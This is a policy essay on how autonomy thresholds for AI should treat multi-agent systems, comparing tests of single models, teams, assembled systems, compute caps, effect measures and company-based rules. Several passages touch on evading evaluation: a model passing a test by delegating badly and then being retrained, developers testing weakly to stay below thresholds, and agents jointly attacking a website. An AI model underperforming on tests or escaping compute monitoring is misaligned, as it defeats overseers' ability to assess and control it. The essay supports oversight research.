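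Besides, almost every agent test depends on settings, such as reasoning effort and access to a command line. Few people would credit a model's programming score to the product rather than the model because someone had to switch the command line on. The objection does show that a tester shouldn't simply adopt each company's best mode, since that would compare OpenAI's engineering with Anthropic's. A fairer test would give every model the same basic tools for starting, briefing and messaging copies, set one budget for all the tokens the model and its copies use, and let the model decide how many copies to start or whether to work alone. It would also need a run without those tools. Brown's account of the earlier reasoning models suggests that some models do worse when messages keep arriving, and a model shouldn't look less capable because it used an optional tool badly.

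### Open-weight models

The distinction between model and setting has practical consequences for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI can limit ultra to certain subscriptions, watch how customers use it and withdraw it after an incident. It has less control over teams that customers build themselves, and its programming interface already lets developers start several subagents in a single request, but these agents still run on OpenAI's machines. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people who download the model can ignore any product setting that limits the number of agents.

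The model may also change after the test. Jha and colleagues trained openly available Qwen3 models on mazes using eight H200 processors, a small setup by industry standards. If the same approach works on larger models, a developer could publish a model that delegates badly and passes the test, and someone else could then train it to cooperate. This is more a reason for caution than evidence of a present danger, because a frontier-scale model would need far more computing power and nobody has shown that training on mazes carries over to real projects.

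If the developer will keep the model's weights, it may be enough to test the model's ability to delegate as it stands, and to test again when the developer retrains it or offers a new parallel mode. If the weights will become public, the developer can't withdraw them after a bad result, so the test before release would need to include some training in cooperation, as a rough estimate of what others could add. That makes the test more expensive, and whoever writes the rule has to decide how much training to try, which is much the same problem as choosing a number of copies.

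## The view that the strongest system a deployer can assemble should be tested

A deployer can get more out of a model even without further training, by adding copies of it, another company's model, search tools, a shared memory or reviewers that check each answer. On the third view, the test should cover the strongest system a deployer could assemble this way.

Supporters argue that an autonomy threshold should apply to the finished system because that is the only thing that affects the outside world. A firm could buy a model that stays below the threshold, combine fifty copies of it with good tools, and end up running a system that exceeds it. ExxonMobil's drilling system, which the company rated a level higher than any of its subagents, is a mild case of this. The parts may also come from different developers, in which case nobody has tested the combination until the deployer does. Agents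 can also do harm as a group. Understanding AI describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents split up the work of attacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

Unlike the second view, this one lets engineers design the roles, choose the models and tune the instructions. Supporters accept that the score will partly reflect the engineers' skill, because a deployer would have engineers too.

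### What 10,000 agents contributed to a proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

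The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI was still training. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their own group. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to different groups, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. That group finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

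People steered the run as well. After a smaller group solved a related problem, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems and showed them that solution. They switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. They also had Codex collect the best ideas from each group and used them to write new prompts, including prompts for the group that succeeded. An autonomy test wouldn't allow this much help, so the run is better evidence of what OpenAI's staff and agents can do together than of what the agents can do alone.

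Work on the Navier–Stokes problem took about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, not counting the text the agents read, but OpenAI hasn't published what the internal model costs to run.

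The theorem looks sound, but the written proof remains in question. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. In one lemma, the paper's bound requires four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean version requires five. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, GPT-6 Astra may have done some of the mathematics itself when it was supposed to be translating, and the system that solved the problem would include both models.

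The Clay Institute considers awarding its prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable outlet, stood for at least two years and won general acceptance, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported. In it, the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

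It is hard to say how much using 10,000 agents helped, because OpenAI never tried a smaller team on the same problem. The nearest comparison is the related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. OpenAI had listed that problem among its "easier" ones, so we can't infer from it how 100 agents would have done on Navier–Stokes.

According to Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't checked because runs of that size cost so much. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, giving most of the credit to the model.

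Brown works on multi-agent systems himself, so he has little obvious reason to play them down, but his 10% is an impression, not a measurement. The futurist Ramez Naam makes a similar point that we know how many agents OpenAI used in the run but not what the additional ones achieved. Credit may also be hard to divide between the model and the number of agents. If one instance would have needed years, and 10,000 copies of an older model would have failed, then getting the result in four days required both the new model and the team of agents.

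To apply a threshold, a tester only needs to know whether the whole system crosses it, so Brown's remark is not an argument against testing systems. But if he is right, testing the model alone would already have provided most of the warning.

### Systems built from models that customers can buy

OpenAI used a model that nobody else had, but Google's AI co-mathematician runs on standard commercial Gemini models with no special training, so another company could in principle build something like it. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a project coordinator that divides a problem into workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which sends subagents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, and reviewer agents check the reports. The agents share files, and a mathematician normally steers the project by talking to the project coordinator.

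In May 2026 Google reported how a system it had built on Gemini 3.1 Pro performed on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. The developers switched off the system's conversation with the user and gave it 48 hours per problem. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the runs. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, the highest score on the original problem set at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro itself had scored 19%.

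This is probably the best example in support of the third view. If a law had set a limit of 40%, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored well below it, but the co-mathematician would have exceeded it. The assembled system also beat every other model that Epoch AI had tested by then, so a regulator that ranked models by their individual scores would have focused on the wrong model.

But the two systems were tested under different conditions. Epoch AI ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in its standard harness, which has a Python interpreter and a hard limit on tokens. The co-mathematician had no limit on tokens or model calls. Google's Zheng and colleagues don't give a price, but say that each attempt took about as many model and tool calls as a long session of AI-assisted programming. Tools also helped. On one of Google's own test problems, about tilings, the co-mathematician turned the core of the question into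 a logic puzzle and gave it to a standard solver program, while Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted a much harder theoretical solution. An unknown part of the 29-point gain therefore has nothing to do with the number of agents. A supporter of this view can accept this, since a deployer who builds such a system gets the tools, tokens and agents together.

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has gone further in mixing models from several developers. In its first large project, a swarm of agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. Lin does not give the browser's cost or a result for a single agent.

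The second project produced better data. Cursor asked a swarm to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Planner agents split the work, worker agents wrote the code, and other agents reviewed it and settled conflicting edits. Cursor then measured how many of several million test queries the new database answered correctly.

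Lin reports that every mix of models produced similar quality, but at very different costs. A swarm that used Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as worker cost $1,339. A swarm that used GPT-5.5 for both jobs cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers.

In a controlled comparison, Cursor ran an older and a newer version of the swarm with the same models for the same time. After four hours the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits, and Cursor paused it within two hours, while the new swarm had fewer than a thousand in four hours. Part of the improvement was speed, because the old swarm with Claude Fable 5 as planner eventually passed every test too, though it needed over six times as much code.

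Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusion from them, so the project can't establish whether a swarm beats a single agent. It shows that a test of an assembled system can go out of date even when the models inside it stay the same.

### How a weaker model can reach a stronger one's level

Most thresholds would impose duties or a ban on models above a line and let models below it go to more people with fewer conditions. This only works if a deployer can't easily make a model below the line as capable as one above it. The evidence that matters most here comes from very small models, which Żywot, Chen and colleagues tested in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (January 2026).

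They used two openly available Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The smaller one was the lead agent for three subagents: one searched the web, one wrote and ran code, and one read files. The subagents couldn't talk to each other. The lead agent worked from a short structured record of what the team had done so far instead of rereading the whole history at every step. The larger model worked alone with direct access to the same tools. In the table, the single agents and the lead agent could all write out their reasoning before acting.

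| Benchmark | 8B alone, with tools | 8B team | 32B alone, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several documents) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (expert questions in many fields) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

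On AIME, a threshold of 42% for single agents would have stopped the larger model and let the smaller one through, yet the smaller model's team scored 55%. A threshold on training compute has the same weakness, because the smaller model took roughly a quarter of the compute to train, if both models learned from the same amount of text. The team's speed would not have put a deployer off either, since it answered an average query in 8.5 seconds, against 34.3 seconds for the larger model on the same two processors.

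Using a team probably contributed little to the tie on GAIA. The team answered 38 of the 165 questions correctly and the 8-billion-parameter model alone answered 36, a difference that could easily be luck. The small model had scored 4.8% without tools or written reasoning, so nearly all of the improvement came from these two additions, which a single agent can also use.

On AIME, the gain over the single small agent was 15 points, but the lead agent never called a subagent when it could reason before acting. When Żywot and colleagues removed the structured record, the score fell from 55.0% to 36.7%. The gain apparently came from how the scaffold organised one instance's memory. This supports testing whole systems but gives no reason to count copies.

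These models all belong to one family and are far weaker than current commercial ones. Google's result suggests that assembly can also put a frontier model ahead of its rivals, but that comparison did not match budgets. A regulator would want the same controlled experiment run on large models before deciding how far to trust a ranking of single agents.

### Systems without an upper limit

The main objection to this view is that "the strongest system" has no definite meaning. A deployer can always add more agents, spend more money, write a better scaffold or wait for a new tool. The score of any system the tester builds shows only that systems can be at least that good. The developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of these systems exist, and it can hardly be responsible for all of them.

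Mixed teams make this problem worse. In the small-model study, the 8-billion-parameter lead agent scored 23.0% on GAIA with subagents of 1.7 billion parameters. If every model were given the score of the best system that contains it, those subagents would have the same rating as their lead agent, and a very weak model in a frontier team would count as a frontier model. The rule would have to specify which other models the system may contain, perhaps only those weaker than the one under test.

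One reply is to add a safety margin. The tester tries a reasonable system, and the law sets its line somewhat lower to allow for better systems later. But the right margin is hard to choose because the gains vary so much. Ultra mode raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by two to three points on the benchmarks OpenAI reported, the small team gained between 1 and 15 points over a single small agent, and the co-mathematician gained 29. With the line at 40% on FrontierMath, a ten-point margin would have missed Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 21-point margin would have caught it, but the rule would then cover every model that scores 19% or more, whether or not anyone could build a strong system from it. Cursor's two swarms suggest that the right margin also changes within months. A margin can cover modest improvements on a system the tester has already tried, but it is a poor substitute for testing a system in the first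 place.

A stated maximum budget makes the test finite. The rule might require testing the strongest system that runs for at most $10,000 and 48 hours on each task. Other testers can then repeat the test, and a deployer can't avoid it by renaming its agents. The budget has to be revised regularly, since falling prices let the same money buy more. It also has to cover engineering, because people could otherwise spend months finding a good arrangement of agents before the run starts.

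No affordable budget would have reached the scale of the Navier–Stokes run, and even OpenAI found the comparison with 1,000 agents too expensive. Testing at several budgets would help. If the score levels off between $1,000 and $10,000, there is less reason to worry about what a larger budget would achieve. If it is still climbing, the regulator knows that the result is a poor guide to what richer deployers could do. Google's experiment put no limit on the co-mathematician's tokens, so it can't show what budget would have been enough to reach 48%.

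The third reply borrows from product safety law, where a manufacturer has to consider the uses it could reasonably expect. A developer would test the systems that a competent deployer is likely to build and wouldn't be responsible for unusual ones. The small-model team would clearly need testing, because a lead agent with search and coding subagents is one of the most common designs. Planners and workers that divide a large programming job are also foreseeable by now, though Cursor's purpose-built system for tracking changes may not be.

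Developers can foresee a system more easily than its results. OpenAI assembled the Navier–Stokes agents itself, yet Brown said of the Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The standard should therefore require developers to foresee the arrangement and then test it, rather than predict its results. This would still give them a reason to claim that they foresaw very little. A regulator could prevent much of the argument over what was foreseeable by publishing a short list of reference systems, such as a lead agent with subagents, a team with reviewers and a planner-and-worker swarm, and updating it as practice changes.

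The three replies work better together. Testers can use the reference list to choose which systems to build and the budget to set how far to push each one, so the margin has to cover only what the tests left out. Deployers have an easier task than developers because the system they plan to use already exists, or soon will. They can test it directly and, whatever their legal duties, don't need to imagine every other system.

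## The view that resources, effects or operators should be counted instead of copies

The first three views all need a rule about how many copies to allow: one, as many as the model chooses, or as many as a deployer can afford. Supporters of the fourth view think copies are the wrong thing to count, because a deployer can change the number of copies without changing what the system does.

Suppose a law limited the booking application to one agent. The firm could have a single instance build the database, then the server, then the pages, with the scaffold replacing the conversation with a summary after each part. The work would take longer but might use about as many tokens as the team did. The log would list one agent. If a scaffold instead restarted the model before every action, the log would list hundreds of agents for one long run.

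Copies and thinking time also compete for the same chips. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model can later run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy does 100 times as much computation on its task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, although the total computation stays the same.

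### Capping the resources a system may use

Ord's main argument concerns laws that single out models by the computation used to train them. Such laws assume that a model's power is more or less fixed when training ends. But a model can also do better if it uses more computation at run time, which researchers call inference. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

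Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual computation at run time gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training computation. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, although its training was well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Ord notes that many methods stop improving long before such multiples, but that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini. The rule draws on studies from 2021 and 2023, so it is a rough guide at best for teams of agents.

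*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends the obvious remedy of counting run-time computation as well. Ord expects this to cause serious problems, because the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. That is awkward for a developer, who can't know before release how much computation customers will buy. I think it matters less for a rule aimed at deployers, who can see how much they are using.

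Anthony Aguirre proposed limits on both stages in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025. He also proposed the triple test of capability, generality and autonomy mentioned at the start.

| | Total operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must report to a regulator | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Hard cap | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |
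| Navier–Stokes run, rough estimate without training | 10²³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Under the method in the essay's *Appendixes*, the regulator would add up every computation that could have changed a given output, including the training of every model involved. Copies that contribute to the same output are therefore counted together. In the booking application, the total would include running all six instances and training the one model whose weights they share. If the firm moved one subagent to a cheaper model, that model's training would count too. Copies that serve unrelated customers would be counted separately, because they don't affect each other's outputs. This method is a better way to define a team than asking the operator how many agents it has.

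The count starts from the last point at which a person significantly changed the input. This makes some sense for an autonomy rule, since it measures what the machines did between human interventions. It also gives an operator a reason to have someone rewrite the instructions now and then, as OpenAI's researchers did during the Navier–Stokes run. Aguirre isn't fully consistent about the larger cap, 10²⁷. The chapter applies it to everything behind an output, but the worked example in the appendixes applies it to training alone, in which case only the speed limit would restrain a team.

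Neither cap would have stopped the Navier–Stokes run, unless training OpenAI's model had already used up the allowance. The estimate in the table assumes 10¹² operations for each of the 130 billion output tokens, spread over 88 hours. It leaves out the text the agents read, but the speed would have to be about 250 times higher to reach the speed cap. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, and he says a computation limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous general AI unless it is quite low. To address autonomy, he relies mainly on liability law and licensing.

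A cap meant to limit autonomy would have to be much lower, and the choice of unit would then matter more. Tokens are the easiest unit to check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record the tokens in each request. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. A spending cap also covers search and other tools, but two systems can do the same work at very different prices, as Cursor's database swarms did. A $5,000 cap would have allowed the cheaper swarm but not the more expensive one.

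Operations are a fairer unit, but they are harder for an outsider to verify. Aguirre would have the chips count operations and require new permission after a set number. Each chip could also carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit how much hardware a team of agents could use, however its operator labelled them.

Any fixed budget buys more each year. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the new model costs 40% less to run on typical work than Opus 5, which came out two months earlier. If that is right, the same money buys about two thirds more work, and from a better model. Price cuts and faster chips don't weaken a cap on operations, but better algorithms do. Aguirre concedes that algorithms may make it necessary to lower the caps, or may make computation largely irrelevant.

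His answer is to let an international agency lower the limit when algorithms improve, or raise it if that proves safe. This could work, but the agency would first have to build and test some systems to find out what they can do within the current limit. It would therefore have to decide how many agents to use in those tests, even if the law capped only resources and didn't mention the number of copies.

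### Measuring effects

The second version measures what a system changes, regardless of how it works. Anthropic has tried this for one effect, the speed of AI research, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed safety commitments. The threshold is reached when AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic estimated that "effective" training computation, which accounts for improvements in algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period. Two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

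Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the doubling refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. If researchers write code twice as fast but still wait for the same chips to run their experiments, their productivity may double while progress speeds up much less.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applied the test in September and reported that the company's own monitoring had found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. "AI-attributable" excludes gains from hiring people or buying chips, and "sustained" excludes short bursts. Anthropic also judged the model to be far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

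This approach avoids the dispute over copies because nobody has to choose a team size for the test. If Anthropic's staff run thousands of agents, the pace of research reflects whatever those agents contribute, and agents that do nothing useful add nothing. But the result depends on Anthropic's staff, chips and data as well as the model. A different laboratory could get a larger or smaller boost from the same model, and the test is almost no guide to what happens when a customer uses the model to run a business.

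It also relies on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. METR received some unpublished results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the company's February 2026 risk report. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic says external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the testing is weaker support for that conclusion than an audit would be.

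Judgement also plays a large part. In February, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached an earlier research threshold was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that models had maxed out Anthropic's autonomy tests and that the company was now relying on "vibes".

A more basic problem is that effects can be measured only after they occur. Suppose research doubles in speed and the company needs six months to be sure that the change is sustained. By then it will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate, and may have released two or three new models. The delay is worse for harms than for research, because a company that measured only effects would not learn that a system can run a cyberattack until it had run one.

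Supporters can reply that a developer usually uses a model internally before selling it, so some effects show up before the public is exposed. This helps protect customers, but doesn't address risks inside the company. A better reply is to combine the measurement with a forecast, as METR's first question does. A forecast can be made before release, but it has to rest on tests of what the model can do, and for those tests someone must choose a scaffold and how many agents to run. The measured effects can then be used to check the forecast. If research speeds up far more than the tests suggested, the testers probably used too weak a system.

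### Regulating the organisation

The third version focuses on the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law should apply to large AI developers because of their spending rather than the properties of any one model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open the duties, which could range from publishing safety information to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

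In their argument about multi-agent systems, they ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. In another example, a developer has a very capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with it. Neither is a serious risk alone, but together they might be. A law that applies to models one at a time would miss the combination, while a law that applies to the company could require it to assess everything it runs.

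A company-based law also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers adjust models, combine them and change their scaffolds all the time, so a law that applies to each "new model" has to define when a change is big enough to count. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company would report major new capabilities at regular intervals and disclose any big decision likely to add more. Both duties would apply whether the gain came from new weights or from a thousand extra agents.

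They also argue that if a dangerous test result brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look very hard, which is a problem for all the threshold tests discussed so far. It might test only one instance because a team would score higher. A spending trigger removes that incentive, since the company is covered whatever its tests find. But it doesn't guarantee good tests, and a regulator would still have to say which systems the company must examine.

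Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They argue that courts and regulators already handle this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such splitting would be obvious.

Small operators who rent large teams are harder to deal with, because a firm with ten employees could run thousands of agents without ever coming under the law. Willison estimates that the output for a project the size of the Navier–Stokes run would cost well under 1% of the trigger. That spending might not count towards the trigger at all, because the sample text covers spending on developing and training models, not on using them.

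The natural reply is to regulate the companies that rent out the agents. Most of the strongest models run on machines that their developers or large cloud companies control, and the law could require those companies to identify heavy users and watch for dangerous projects. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor or control run-time computation and found that fifteen already have a commercial basis, including customer identification, limits on each customer's usage and means of shutting a system down. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. They show that a commercial tool exists, not that it would satisfy a regulator. A customer can spread work over many accounts, for example, and Ansari found no tool that would be adequate against a well-resourced state running the models itself.

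This reply also does not cover operators who download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider monitors them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

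## Whether teams still win when the budget is equal

Much of the debate about teams goes back to Anthropic's 2025 research system, which outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. A team typically used about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, but later writers sometimes make the increase look much larger. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) reports the gain over a single agent alongside "roughly 15×" the token use, although that figure compares a team with a chat.

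If a team of agents does no better than a single agent with the same budget, a tester can leave teams out and give one agent a generous budget. If the team still does better, testing only one agent understates what a deployer could get for the same money.

To equalise budgets, researchers first have to decide what to count. Anthropic's subagents ran a cheaper model than the lead agent, so the team's bill was probably less than 3.75 times as high as a single agent's. In the customer-service tests in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If Yang and Shi had counted both, most of a team's total would have come from rereading the same instructions, so they counted only the tokens that the agents wrote. Other researchers count hidden reasoning, model calls or dollars, and a team can match a single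 agent on one of these while exceeding it on another.

### Why messages between agents can lose information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Suppose a question, such as where the director of a particular film was born, needs facts from several documents. A single agent reads all the documents and answers. In a team, subagents read the documents and write notes, and the lead agent answers from the notes alone.

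Call the correct answer Y, the documents C and the notes M. The subagents write the notes from the documents, so the notes can't contain anything about the answer that the documents lack. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, puts this as

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the mutual information between the answer and the documents, or how much a perfect reader's uncertainty about Y would fall after reading C.

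By the same reasoning, the lowest achievable error rate with the documents is never higher than with the notes. If the best possible reader of the notes gets 30% of the questions wrong, a reader with the documents could write the same notes, answer from them in the same way and also get 30% wrong. It might do better by using something the notes left out.

Real models, however, may overlook facts in a long or messy context, and Tran and Kiela account for this in their argument. Their theorem guarantees that the part of the documents a model effectively uses contains no more information than the whole, but not that it contains more than a team's notes. If three subagents each read ten pages carefully, one of them may report a fact on page 27 that a single agent reading all 30 pages would have missed.

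The argument is also weaker for agents with tools. A subagent that searches the web can open pages that the single agent never did, so its notes can contain information that wasn't in the single agent's context. Arguably, the fair comparison is a single agent that reads every page the subagents read, but that may be more text than it can use well, or hold at all. Finally, the inequality doesn't include the token budget. The theorem shows that passing notes can lose information, but not how best to use a given number of tokens, so the equal-budget claim depends mainly on experiments.

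### What happened on text questions

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts to answer, taken from the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each setup had a cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and the members of a team had to share the same cap.

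The experiments covered five kinds of team. The main comparison was with a sequential team, in which a planner splits the question into steps, workers take the steps in turn and a final agent combines the results. In a debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other. In the parallel-roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work side by side. The table gives the average accuracy over the four models and both benchmarks.

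| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The teams clearly won only at a cap of 100 tokens, where neither they nor the single agent could do much reasoning. At every higher cap, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best, but the gap narrowed as the cap rose. The parallel-roles team was 3.7 points behind at 1,000 tokens and only 0.3 points behind at 10,000, because the single agent had almost stopped improving by then. A single agent seems to use a small budget better, but these results are weaker evidence about a deployer with more money than one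 agent can put to use.

Equal caps didn't always lead to equal token use. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 tokens of visible reasoning per MuSiQue question as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential team. The team still answered fewer questions correctly, 28.7% against 33.1%. It solved 72 questions that the single agent missed, and missed 124 that the single agent solved. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent didn't consider but more often led it away from the question.

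Tran and Kiela's theory allows an exception in which a team can catch up when a single agent struggles with its context. To test this, they damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect. When they instead added sentences that were on topic but irrelevant, the single agent kept its lead throughout. The results support the exception in general, but agents rarely work with text in which 70% of the tokens are random. The irrelevant sentences are closer to what an agent meets in a real project.

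### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Answering short questions from text is only a small part of what agents do. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of tasks, running nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that require many steps and tool use. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: one whose members never communicate, one with a lead agent, one whose members talk as peers, and a hybrid of the last two. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same across all 260 combinations they tested.

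The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a lead agent did 80.8% better than a single agent. This gain is relative, so if the single agent solved 30% of the tasks, the team would solve about 54%. On web research, a team of peers did 9.2% better. On planning tasks from a game, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

Different agents can look up a company's revenue, debts and competitors at the same time because no lookup depends on another. In a plan, each step uses up or produces something that the next step depends on. Agents that share the planning therefore have to keep exchanging messages about what has changed, and under a fixed budget those messages leave fewer tokens for reasoning. Kim and colleagues found a similar, smaller penalty on tasks that involve many tools, since each agent in a team has less of the budget left for learning to use them.

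Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less when the single agent was already good. They estimated that adding agents tends to help when the single agent's accuracy is below about 45% and to hurt when it is higher. They published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

The 45% rule is less certain than it looks. If it held everywhere, a law that set its line at 80% could ignore teams, because any model close to the line would be past the point where teams help. But the rule comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results, which combines a small general benefit from extra agents (a coefficient of 0.040) with a penalty that grows with the single agent's score (0.236). The break-even point is where the two cancel. Yang and Shi point out that the penalty is no longer statistically significant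 after correcting for the tendency of results in the same group to move together. In a check on two further sets of results, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases, but each case had only 20 tasks, and the check used the best of four team designs as the team's result.

Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company and has to follow the company's policy. In their team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another read and changed the database, and a third advised on policy. They limited the team's output tokens based on how many the single agent had used. Over about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 points lower,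 with a 95% interval from 12 to 44 points. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

Those numbers probably exaggerate the disadvantage of teamwork, because the planning agent never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to follow exactly about three quarters of its orders to change a record. Yang and Shi had built a repaired version of the team but didn't run the full experiment with it. Still, the token limit wasn't the team's only problem, because even without it the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many output tokens.

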